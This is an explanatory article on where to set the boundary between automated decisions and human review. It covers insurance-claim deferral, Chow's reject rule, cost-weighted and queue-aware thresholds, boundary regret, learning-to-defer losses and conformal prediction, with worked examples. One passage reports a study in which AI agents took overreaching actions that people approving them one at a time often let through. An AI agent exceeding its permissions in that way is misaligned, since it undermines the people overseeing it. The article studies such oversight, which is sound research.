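# Where the boundary between automated decisions and human deferral should sit

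## What a deferral boundary is

Many organisations let software decide routine cases and pass the rest to staff. Insurers do this with claims, and online platforms do it with posts that users report. The deferral boundary is the rule that determines which cases the software decides and which go to a person. Research in computer science, economics and medicine now bears on where that boundary should be.

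Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 small claims in a day. Software checks each customer's invoice against the policy and pays or refuses 850 of the claims without staff review. It hands the other 150 to claims staff, called reviewers, to decide. Each handover is a deferral, so the deferral rate is 15%. Over the following week, customers complain about some of the automatic decisions, and staff reverse 30 of those decisions. Each reversal is an override, in which a person replaces a decision or recommendation the system has already made. In total, 180 claims left the automated path through deferral or override, so the exception rate is 18%.

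The German insurer Allianz runs something close to this in its German pet insurance. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025. Models check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against policy data, and uncertain cases go to staff. The remaining 50.3% is the deferral rate only if every claim started on the automated path. If a company sends its complicated claims straight to staff, the system can't defer them, so they belong in neither the deferral rate nor the exception rate.

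### Three arrangements that look alike

In the pet insurance example, the system either decides a claim or passes it to a person. Machine learning researchers study this arrangement as "learning to defer". *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes it as a mutually exclusive choice in which either the model or the human expert makes the prediction for each case.

Allianz also launched a tool called Insurance Copilot in 2024 for car claims in Austria. The tool summarises the claim and the contract, compares invoices with the description of the incident, and suggests next steps. According to Allianz, the claims handler makes the final decision on every claim. There is no deferral here because the system never had the authority to decide, though the designer of such a tool does control what the person sees.

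A third Allianz system, Project Nemo, handles Australian claims for food that spoils in a power cut. Seven AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) check the coverage, the weather and the signs of fraud, and work out a payment. The last agent writes a summary, and a person decides on the payment, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. So the person approves or rejects a finished proposal. Coding assistants work the same way when the user has to approve each command before it runs.

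All three get called "human in the loop", which makes it easy to apply a finding about one to another, even though their results can differ. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which paid online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with and without help from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model when the experiment ran in 2024. People working without the AI got 68.9% right. People who saw the AI's probability that each statement was true and decided every case themselves got 72.3%. The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. When the system decided the cases on which the AI was confident and sent people the rest, along with the AI's probability, accuracy reached 74.9%.

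People were worth keeping for the cases where the AI was uncertain. When the AI put the probability of truth at 50%, and so was no better than a coin flip, people were right 62% of the time. But participants gave the AI too little weight when it was confident. They would have done better to copy it whenever it put the probability below 33% or above 69%. Someone who had run only the advice experiment would have concluded that people made the AI's results worse, and would have removed them.

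These figures also illustrate complementarity, where people and a system together do better than the better of the two alone. Deferral met that standard in the experiment (74.9% against 73.3%). Advice did not, but advised people did better than unaided people, so advice would have looked successful in a study that made only that comparison. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments on human-AI collaboration, also uses the better of the two alone as its baseline. Complementarity depends largely on whether people have information that the system lacks. In the theoretical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people treat the AI's information as independent of their own even where the two overlap. If the overlap is severe, the AI alone becomes the best choice as soon as it is more accurate than the person.

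Advice also carries the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on 259 clinicians, who read hospital case histories and chose treatments for three possible causes of respiratory failure. For conditions for which the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time with no AI and 50% when they saw its prediction.

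Hiding a model's harmful predictions may not fully restore people's accuracy. Most simulations of deferral combine the model's answers on the cases it keeps with people's unaided answers on the rest, which assumes that knowing a case was deferred doesn't affect how people decide it. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption by replacing the harmful predictions with the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians' accuracy recovered only partly, to 55%. They failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they had no AI. Perhaps they took the message as a sign that the condition was absent. They could still see the model's predictions for the patient's other conditions, and the study used online vignettes, so the effect may well differ when a system defers a whole case on a real ward.

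People can even be more accurate when they know that an AI has deferred to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal, using only photographs on which an AI had deferred. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they knew nothing about the AI and 61.9% when they knew that it had deferred. The researchers suspect that people expected a hard picture and concentrated. Showing them the AI's uncertain prediction lowered their accuracy. So people's unaided accuracy can overestimate or underestimate their accuracy as reviewers, and finding out which requires an experiment.

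Approval also differs from deferral. A reviewer who gets 150 difficult claims knows that each one needs thought, but someone who gets 1,000 proposals, most of them fine, gets used to approving them without thinking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved an AI agent's actions one at a time let through about 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. A high approval rate also doesn't show that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work.

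### Three ways to draw the boundary

The simplest boundary is a threshold on the model's confidence. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) formalises this by giving each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system decides cases that score above a threshold τ, chosen by the designer, and defers the rest. The share of cases above the threshold is the coverage, so the deferral rate is one minus the coverage. A designer can set a tolerable error rate and maximise coverage, or set the coverage and minimise the error. An insurer with enough staff to review 15% of its claims would fix coverage at 85%. It would collect confidence scores on past claims not used in training and set τ at the 15th percentile of those scores.

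This can save a lot of work. Bondi and colleagues studied a wildlife project that produces about 109,000 images a month, and estimated that deferring 1% of them would cut human labelling from about 302 hours to about 3. The scores also predicted the model's errors well. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred.

How meaningful a 90% threshold is depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 claims it rates 80% likely to be valid will turn out valid. People can also be badly calibrated. In the fact-checking experiment, 29% of the statements that participants rated as definitely false were true. Good calibration alone is not enough. About 65% of the statements in that experiment were true, so a model that gave every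 statement a 65% probability of being true would have been well calibrated but useless for choosing which ones to defer.

The model's confidence also doesn't account for the reviewer's accuracy. A low score means that the model is likely to be wrong, but the person may be just as likely to be wrong. The second kind of boundary therefore defers a case when a person is more likely than the model to get it right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that adding people to an AI helped mainly on tasks where the two were close in accuracy and people were reasonably good. Adding people changed little on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which both did poorly in the study.

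The comparison needs an estimate of how often people are right on each type of case, but the boundary limits the data available for that estimate. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for some decisions. A lender, for example, sees repayment only on the loans it grants. The insurer above learns how its staff judge the 150 claims it defers, but almost nothing about how they would have judged the other 850. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that has this problem while it learns its deferral rule in operation, since its own deferrals determine which human feedback it gets.

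A boundary can also depend on the kind of decision or the stakes, regardless of how accurate the system or the person is. Allianz sends potential rejections of Australian food claims to experienced claims handlers. For AI agents, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. The gate blocks some actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. Some laws also reserve certain decisions for people. A boundary can combine stakes with confidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

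The three rules can give different results for the same claim. Suppose a customer claims €60 for her cat's treatment and sends a blurred invoice from a clinic abroad. The model gives a 60% probability that the policy covers it. Audits of past claims suggest that staff get this type right 52% of the time, because they see the same blurred invoice. A confidence threshold of 90% sends the claim to staff. Under the comparison rule, the system keeps it because 60% is higher than 52%. A rule that reserves refusals and payments above €1,000 for people also leaves it with the system, but without considering accuracy.

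If the claim were for €6,000, the stakes rule would send it to a person, and the other two rules would give the same results as before. If it were still for €60 but staff could phone the clinic for a clean copy, their accuracy on such claims might rise to 90%, and the comparison rule would then also defer. Where that boundary belongs therefore depends partly on what the reviewer has the time and means to find out.

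### What the evidence has to show

Whichever rule an organisation uses, review is worthwhile only if reviewers improve on what the system would have decided on the same cases by more than the review costs. Suppose staff change the system's provisional answer on 40 of the 150 deferred claims, 25 times for the better and 15 times for the worse, for a net gain of ten correct decisions. The decision value of review is the expected gain from such changes, weighted by how much each one matters. The insurer has to compare that value with the cost of all 150 reviews, including the 110 that changed nothing.

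Reviewers' general accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases, because a boundary that works as intended sends people the hard ones. Individual volunteers on the wildlife project agreed with the consensus label on about 96% of images, while the online participants who judged deferred images without any message about the AI were right on 58.4%. This gap overstates the problem somewhat, because the two groups were different people and the researchers had picked images so that the model was wrong on exactly half.

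Even when deferring to people improves accuracy, the gain may be too small to justify the time it takes. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to predict what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still defer 13.9% of statements to people, but accuracy would be only about 0.4 percentage points higher than if the AI decided everything. That is roughly 35 reviews for each additional correct answer, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o. Participants took about 47 seconds per statement on average, so each additional correct answer would require nearly half an hour of human review.

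## Where decision theory puts the boundary

In decision theory, the system should hand a case to a human reviewer when the expected loss from doing so is lower than the expected loss from deciding the case itself. The main disagreements are about what to count in the expected loss from handing a case over. The oldest version of the rule leaves out the reviewer's mistakes.

### Chow's reject rule

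C. K. Chow, an engineer at the computer maker Burroughs, derived a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read characters printed on cheques and other business documents. A badly printed digit could resemble two characters almost equally, and Chow wanted the machine to reject it instead of guessing. He gave the rule a simpler form in 1970, while at IBM. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers.

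Count a wrong decision as a cost of 1 and a right one as 0, and let c be the cost of a review on the same scale. If a wrong claim decision costs an insurer €100 on average and a review takes €12 of staff time, c is 0.12. Now let p be the probability that the model's preferred answer is right. Letting the model decide has an expected cost of 1 − p, and handing the case over costs c. Deferral is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, which is the same as

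p < 1 − c.

With c at 0.12, the system defers every claim on which the model is less than 88% sure. The relative costs of error and rejection determine the best confidence threshold, as Hellman and Raviv (1970) explain in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states that, for any measure of loss, the system should reject a case when the model's expected loss on it reaches c.

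For yes-or-no decisions, a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile, even if the reviewer is perfect, because the model's top answer always has a probability of at least 50%.

Returns also shrink as the system defers more. Chow showed that the threshold determines what share of newly deferred cases would have been errors. If the insurer defers claims below 80% confidence and then raises the threshold slightly, the model would have got one in five of the newly deferred claims wrong. At a threshold of 95%, it would have got one in twenty wrong, and the other nineteen reviews go to claims it had right.

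These results hold only if the probabilities are exact. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off between errors and rejects when the probability estimates are inexact, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For the insurer, that could mean one threshold for paying claims and another for refusing them.

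The larger problem is that the derivation implicitly assumes the reviewer never makes a mistake, since it assigns each deferred case a fixed loss of c and adds nothing for reviewer errors. This probably did little harm in Chow's setting, where rejected characters went to a rescan or manual inspection and a clerk could usually read the digit. It is a much worse assumption for disputed insurance claims.

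The assumption can be relaxed a little. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proved that if the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, a reject rule is equivalent to a rule that takes the reviewer into account. If staff get 5% of every kind of claim wrong, the cost of deferring rises by 0.05 and the threshold falls from 88% to 83%. The rules are no longer equivalent when the reviewer is better at some cases than others. In the paper's example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment passes them to a doctor who is even worse at detecting them. The model should keep those cases despite its uncertainty.

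### Comparing the model with the reviewer

Let q be the reviewer's chance of being right on a case. Deferring now has an expected cost of (1 − q) + c, and letting the model decide still costs 1 − p. Deferral is cheaper when

q − p > c.

The system should defer when the reviewer's chance of being right, q, exceeds the model's by more than the cost of the review, c. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) that no other rule has a lower expected cost. They studied cascades, in which a cheap model passes some inputs to an expensive one, but the mathematics is the same when a person comes second. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) also keeps the reviewer's errors and the cost of calling the reviewer as separate terms. This separation is useful because better staff training raises q, while a better screen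 layout may only lower c.

Suppose an insurer's 1,000 claims fall into three groups:

| Group | Claims | Model right | Staff right | Gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 98% | 95% | −0.03 |
| B | 150 | 80% | 90% | +0.10 |
| C | 50 | 60% | 55% | −0.05 |

Deciding all the claims, the model gets 784 + 120 + 30 = 934 right, compared with an average of 922.5 if staff decide them all.

A confidence threshold of 90% defers B and C, which gives 946.5 right decisions with 200 reviews. The comparative rule defers only B and gives 949 with 150 reviews. No confidence threshold can match it, because the model is less confident on C than on B, so any threshold that defers B also defers C.

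Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a confidence threshold does as well as the comparative rule if ranking cases by the model's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the model's advantage over the reviewer. In the example, the orders differ. From lowest to highest, the cases run C, B, A by confidence and B, A, C by advantage.

The two orders can differ because the reviewer is a specialist who is good at only some cases. They can also differ when the right answer is close to random given the available information, so the model is unsure and nobody else can do better. Group C might consist of claims with blurred invoices, like the one for the cat's treatment. Finally, the incoming cases can change after training, which can make the model's confidence misleading even if the reviewer is equally good at all cases.

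So far the reviews have been free. The next table subtracts their cost from the number of right decisions, at two values of c:

| Policy | Reviews | Right decisions | Net, c = 0.05 | Net, c = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides all | 0 | 934 | 934 | 934 |
| Staff decide all | 1,000 | 922.5 | 872.5 | 802.5 |
| Defer B and C | 200 | 946.5 | 936.5 | 922.5 |
| Defer B only | 150 | 949 | 941.5 | 931 |

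With a penalty of 0.05 right decisions per review, deferring B is still the best policy. With a penalty of 0.12, deferring B is worse than full automation, because reviewing a B claim adds only 0.10 right decisions on average. The comparative rule then defers no claims.

Chow's rule, by contrast, still defers both B and C at 0.12, because its threshold is 88%. Reviewing those 200 claims must add more than 200 × 0.12 = 24 right decisions to produce a gain. The model makes 50 errors on them, so the policy would gain 50 − 24 = 26 if staff corrected every one. But staff make mistakes of their own, and the net improvement is only 12.5, so the policy loses 11.5.

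A practical weakness of the comparative rule is that someone has to estimate q. An insurer that audits 50 staff decisions on group C will get an estimate with a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is too large to tell 55% from 60%. But mistakes about close calls do little harm. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the loss from a wrong deferral choice is proportional to how far the case lies from the boundary. If reviews are free, wrongly deferring C loses 2.5 right decisions, while failing to defer B loses 15. An organisation that can audit only a few hundred decisions should therefore look first for groups where the gap might be large. Researchers have also developed training methods that approximate the comparative rule from data.

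### When some errors cost more than others

The rules above treat every error as equally serious, but Chow noted in his 1957 paper that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. His general rule calculates the expected loss of each possible answer and of rejecting, then chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

For yes-or-no decisions where both kinds of error are equally costly, the system defers to a person when the probability of yes is in a band around 50%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which review costs 0.2 times as much as an error. The output is yes when the probability is above 80% and no when it is below 20%, and cases in between go to a person.

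Now suppose that wrongly refusing a valid claim is five times as bad as wrongly paying an invalid one. Let v be the probability that the claim is valid, and keep the loss from a review at 0.2 times the loss from a wrongful payment. Paying has an expected loss of 1 − v, which is below 0.2 when v is above 80%. Refusing has an expected loss of 5v, which is below 0.2 only when v is under 4%. The system therefore automatically pays claims above 80%, refuses those below 4% and defers the rest. An insurer with no reviewers would switch from refusing to paying when v is one in six, where the two expected losses are equal.

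When reviewers are fallible, the same weights apply to their mistakes, which can reverse a comparison based on accuracy. In group C, the model is right 60% of the time and staff 55%. If the model refuses all 50 claims and 20 are valid, its errors have a total weight of 20 × 5 = 100. If staff never refuse a valid claim but wrongly pay 22.5 invalid ones on average, their errors have a total weight of 22.5. Deferring group C then appears to reduce the total by 77.5, even though staff are less accurate.

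Most of that saving comes from changing the automatic decision, though, not from the reviewers. Given these costs, a system with no reviewers should pay all 50 claims. It would be wrong on 30 of them, at a cost of 30. That change saves 70, and the reviewers' judgment saves another 7.5. At 0.12 per claim, the 50 reviews cost 6, so deferral is only just worthwhile. Anyone measuring the benefit of review should compare it with the best automatic decision, since a badly configured system makes its reviewers look much more useful than they are.

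### When reviewers have limited time

Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers, so reviewing one case often means not reviewing another. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, capping the share of cases deferred is equivalent to setting some cost per review. In the claims example, suppose that staff can do 100 reviews and their time is already paid for. The best use of that time is to review 100 claims from group B, which brings the total to 944 right decisions. More B claims are waiting, so each review place is worth 0.10 of a right decision. A new kind of claim that would gain only 0.06 from review should therefore stay with the model, even though reviewing it would add nothing to the wage bill.

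A shortage also makes a bad ranking more harmful. If the insurer sends its 100 least confident claims to staff, they review all 50 of C but only 50 of B. The total is then 936.5, and the insurer loses three quarters of the possible gain.

A daily cap is a simplification, since reviewers work through a queue and its length changes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (October 2026) analyses a language model that passes questions to a pool of experts. Each waiting question adds a cost in every round until an expert answers it. The optimal rule is to defer when the model's chance of being right is below

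1 − M / e,

where e is the cost of an error and M is the marginal cost of deferring. M includes the review itself and the expected increase in later costs from making the queue longer. It is larger when the queue is longer, so the threshold falls as work piles up. Faster experts raise it again.

In the paper's main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. An expert finishes a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions. Chow's rule would defer every question below 75% confidence. Accounting for the wait lowers the threshold to at most about 69%, even when the queue is empty. In the final round, when there are no later questions to delay, the paper's formulas put the threshold at about 9% if seven questions are already waiting. So whether a person reviews a question can depend on how busy the experts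 are.

The experiments also show that results depend heavily on calibration. On a set of medical exam questions, the model's confidence score carried little information about its accuracy. Measured against the ideal policy, a policy that treated the score as accurate had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the best method that learned from expert feedback. But the analysis, like Chow's, assumes that experts are always right. If reviewers hurry when the queue is long, they become less accurate just when they are handling the system's hardest cases, and the threshold should fall further than the formula implies.

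### Reviews that change no decision

Residual expertise is information in a person's judgment that the model lacks. Researchers can test for it by checking whether that judgment improves the model's predictions. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (November 2026), Shah, Mandal and Azhar argue that a positive result isn't enough to justify review, because organisations benefit from better decisions, and a better prediction may lead to the same decision.

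Suppose the model gives a claim a 70% probability of being valid, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The system would pay, since 70% is above 50%. A reviewer would have a 60% chance of finding the claim convincing, which would raise the probability that it is valid to 90%, and a 40% chance of finding it unconvincing, which would lower that probability to 40%. In the second case the insurer should refuse the claim, because refusing would be right 60% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than paying.

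That loss is the boundary regret, which Shah and colleagues define as the regret of keeping the model's action after seeing the person's information. Let b be the updated belief, V(b) the expected reward of the best action given that belief, and R(b) the expected reward of the action that the model had already chosen. Then

boundary regret = V(b) − R(b).

The "boundary" in "boundary regret" is the line between two actions, such as paying and refusing, not the deferral boundary. When the reviewer finds the claim convincing, paying is still best, so the regret is zero. The claim's expected boundary regret is therefore 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

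The main theorem is that this expected regret equals the value of consulting the person. The proof is short:

1. Before the review, the average of the possible updated beliefs equals the current belief. In the example, 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. If the average were anything else, the insurer could improve its current estimate without doing the review.
2. The expected reward of a fixed action therefore doesn't change on average. An insurer that is going to pay whatever the reviewer finds will be right 70% of the time, with or without the review.
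3. The value of consulting the person is the average of V(b) over the possible updated beliefs, minus the expected reward of the model's action today. By step 2, that second quantity equals the average of R(b). The difference is the average of V(b) − R(b), which is the expected boundary regret.

The insurer example is consistent with this. With the review, the insurer is right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of the time, which is 8 percentage points (0.08) better than 70%. Shah and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker, and describe the result as a form of a classical identity about the value of information. The result is mainly useful for its corollary that if no possible finding would move the belief across the line between actions, the review is worth nothing, however much it improves the prediction.

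Where that line is depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the insurer should pay any claim that is more than one-sixth likely to be valid. The unconvincing claim is still 40% likely to be valid, so the insurer pays it anyway. The value of asking the reviewer therefore falls from 0.08 to zero, even though the reviewer knows as much as before.

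#### The chest X-ray test

Shah and colleagues tested how often this happens with real experts, using existing readings of 500 chest X-rays by five radiologists. Each radiologist had checked every image for five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, which gave 25 pairings of radiologist and condition. An image classifier supplied the model's probabilities. For each radiologist, the researchers used the majority vote of the other four as the true answer.

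Within each pairing, they measured how much the radiologist's reading improved the model's prediction on each image, and estimated the boundary regret for the same image. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two. They did this under three reward schemes and changed nothing else:

| Reward scheme | Probability needed to act on the disease | Average correlation | Pairings with a positive correlation |
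|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 1/2 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 |
| Missed disease five times as bad | 1/6 | −0.051 | 15 of 25 |
| False alarm five times as bad | 5/6 | −0.112 | 0 of 7 |

With equal costs, the radiologists' extra information tended to be valuable where it was most informative, but this relationship disappeared when costs were unequal. The third row has only seven pairings because the estimated boundary regret was zero on every image in the other 18. Under that scheme, about 97% of images had no boundary regret even among the tenth where radiologist and model disagreed most. The model rarely gave probabilities near the 5/6 threshold, so a radiologist's reading rarely moved one across it.

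The negative signs deserve less weight than the drop from +0.477. The last correlation is based on seven pairings, and in a larger check with six versions of the classifier and eight radiologists, the averages were +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056, so the middle one changed sign. The other radiologists' votes are also an imperfect measure of the truth, since a reading can predict those votes without being correct.

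Shah and colleagues then asked which images to review when there is time for only a few. With equal costs and a budget of 10% of images, choosing by expected boundary regret gained 8.8 right decisions per 100 images. Choosing the images closest to the line between actions, a simpler method, gained 7.4, most of that benefit. Choosing those where the radiologist was likely to be most informative gained 4.6, not much more than the 3.9 from choosing at random.

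These gains are unusually large because the classifier was weak at that threshold. A gain of 3.9 right decisions per ten randomly reviewed images means the model was wrong on at least 39% of images. A reviewer has few decisions to change when the model is accurate and confident. In a separate test of highly accurate classifiers on everyday photographs, around 95% of the strongest disagreements with human annotators had no boundary regret under any of the three schemes.

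The method also depends on knowing how bad each kind of error is. The researchers tested this by choosing images as if both errors were equally bad, then scoring the results with missed disease counting five times as much. At review budgets of up to 20%, none of the chosen images were among those the correct weighting would have selected. Errors in the model's probabilities also matter. In a simulation, moderately distorting them made about half of the worthless reviews look valuable.

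#### What boundary regret leaves out

Boundary regret is the most a review can gain. Shah and colleagues say that achieving the full gain requires eliciting the person's information correctly, updating the probabilities properly and acting on the result, and that the cost of the review must then be subtracted. In the claim above with equal error costs, the maximum gain is 0.08, so the insurer shouldn't ask for a review that costs 0.12, even if everyone would use the answer perfectly.

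The X-ray test also differs from deferral in who chooses the action. In the test, the radiologists gave a yes or no for each condition, and a statistical model combined their answers with the classifier's probability to choose the action. Under deferral, the person chooses and may weigh the evidence quite differently. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* accounts for this by defining the benefit of AI advice as the value of the information minus a behavioural penalty for using it badly. The advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value. The same penalty has to be subtracted when valuing a reviewer's decisions.

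The penalty can be substantial. In the earlier example, a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment and the boundary regret is zero. Suppose the reviewer ignores the model's 70% estimate that the claim is valid and refuses whenever the claim looks unconvincing. Such claims are still 40% likely to be valid, so refusing has an expected loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2, compared with 0.6 for paying. This happens in 40% of reviews, so the reviewer does worse than approving every claim unread by the equivalent of 0.56 wrongful payments per review on average, before counting the reviewer's time.

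## How algorithms learn when to defer, and how they do on benchmarks

An insurer can apply the comparative rule to three broad groups of claims by auditing past decisions, but real claims differ in hundreds of ways. Learning-to-defer methods compare the model with the reviewer automatically, using past cases labeled with both the right answer and a person's answer.

Madras and colleagues gave the approach its name. They train a model to minimise the combined errors of the model and a human decision-maker. Training can change which cases the person gets, but not how they decide. They tested this on simulated decision-makers because real decision data was hard to obtain.

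Their training method did not always find a good rule. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tried a version of it with simulated experts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the system learned never to defer. During training, the model's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring never looked worthwhile. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a different loss function, which much of the later work builds on or tries to improve.

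### The true loss and its substitute

A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For each past case, let x be the information the model has, y the right answer and m the person's answer. Let h(x) be the model's answer, and let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The system's 0-1 loss on that case is

1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 1],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. When the system keeps the case, the formula counts the model's error, and when it defers, the formula counts the person's. The average over all cases is the system's error rate. An organisation would want to minimise exactly this if all errors were equally bad and reviews were free.

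Neural networks can't train on this loss directly. They learn by gradient descent, in which a program calculates how a slight change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect the loss, then moves each number in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a small adjustment raises this to 31%. The model's answer is still wrong and the loss is still 1, so the program has no basis for choosing that adjustment. Searching for the minimum in other ways is computationally hard. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

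Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more answer. A model that sorts claims into "pay" and "refuse" gets a third output, "defer". The model turns its three scores into shares that add up to 1, and the system takes the option with the largest share. Writing p for a share, the loss on one case is

−log p(y) − 1[m = y] · log p(defer).

The term −log p(y) is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is zero when the right answer's share is 1, and it grows as that share shrinks. The other term applies only if the person got this case right, and it falls as the share for "defer" rises. If the person got the case wrong, only −log p(y) is left, and raising the right answer's share takes some away from "defer" because the shares must add up to 1.

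For an old claim that the insurer should have refused, the model's current shares might be 50% for "pay", 30% for "refuse" and 20% for "defer". If the reviewer correctly refused the claim, the loss is −log 0.3 − log 0.2 = 1.20 + 1.61 = 2.81, using natural logarithms. Gradient descent lowers the score for "pay" and raises the other two. After one step with a step size of 0.5 applied directly to the scores, the shares are 32% for "pay", 39% for "refuse" and 29% for "defer", and the loss falls to 2.19. If the reviewer had wrongly paid the claim, a step of the same size would have produced shares of 39%, 43% and 18%, so the share for "defer" would have fallen instead of rising. Over thousands of claims, "defer" ends up with the largest share for the kinds of claim that reviewers get right more often than the model does.

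### What consistency guarantees

Lowering a surrogate loss is useful only if it also lowers the true error rate. A surrogate is consistent if the rule that minimises it also minimises the true loss. Mozannar and Sontag gave a short proof that their surrogate is consistent.

Consider all the claims that look identical to the model. Let v be the probability that such a claim is valid and q the probability that the reviewer decides it correctly. The average surrogate loss on these claims is

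−v log p(pay) − (1 − v) log p(refuse) − q log p(defer).

A sum like this is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithms. The weights add up to 1 + q, so the best shares are v / (1 + q) for "pay", (1 − v) / (1 + q) for "refuse" and q / (1 + q) for "defer". All three have the same denominator. "Defer" therefore has the largest share exactly when q is larger than both v and 1 − v, which means that the reviewer is more likely to be right than the model. That is the comparative rule with free reviews. For the three groups of claims in the earlier example, it gives these results:

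| Group | Model right | Staff right | Share for model's answer | Share for "defer" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 95% | 50.3% | 48.7% | Keep |
| B | 80% | 90% | 42.1% | 47.4% | Defer |
| C | 60% | 55% | 38.7% | 35.5% | Keep |

The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. Mozannar and Sontag showed what can happen without that flexibility. They simulated cases from two groups, with an expert who was as good as possible on one group and a model that could only separate the answers with a straight line. No single line fitted both groups well. The line should have been fitted to the other group alone, but training with the consistent loss did no better than a simpler method that trains the model without regard to the expert. A variant of the loss, which leaves out the term −log p(y) whenever the expert is right, beat the simpler method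 by 6.4 percentage points on average over 200 trials.

Later researchers looked for surrogates that also work for limited models. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) combines the guarantee above with a second one, that minimising the surrogate finds an error-free rule if the model can represent one. Few workplaces have an error-free rule to find, so the second guarantee is useful mainly as a check that a loss has no obvious defect.

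### Fitting the rule after training

The surrogate trains the model and the deferral rule together. Many organisations can't retrain the model, because it would be too expensive or because another company owns it, but they can still fit the rule on its own. One way is to train a second model to estimate the probability that the reviewer will be right, then defer whenever that probability is higher than the first model's confidence.

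This is the simpler method from Mozannar and Sontag's simulation, and it is also consistent. But it has to learn two models from the same data, which is a disadvantage when data is scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, it reached 62.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.1% for joint training.

With more data, the difference may be small. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) trained one network to classify pictures of clothing and another to predict when each of several artificial specialists would be right. Accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between training the two networks together and training them one after the other. Letting both tasks share part of a network added about 0.4 points.

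The choice among rules fitted afterwards can matter more. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* compares several, with a larger neural network as the expert. They performed similarly on clean data, but the gaps widened when the researchers mislabelled some training data, made some classes rare or gave the expert a speciality. In one test on images of skin lesions with a specialised expert, a plain confidence threshold did very badly. Rules fitted afterwards also let an organisation change its deferral rate when staff are ill or the workload rises, by moving a threshold without retraining anything.

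### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction uses the model's uncertainty to replace its single answer with a set of plausible ones. Suppose an insurer tests its model on 1,000 past claims that it didn't use in training, and finds that the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 22% on 95% of them. The set for a new claim then contains every answer to which the model gives at least 22%. If the model gives "pay" 90% and "refuse" 10%, the set contains only "pay", and the system pays. If the split is 70% to 30%, the set contains both answers and the claim goes to a person.

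If new claims resemble the old ones, the set will contain the right answer about 95% of the time, and a small correction for the sample size makes this a strict guarantee. The method's main attraction is that this holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

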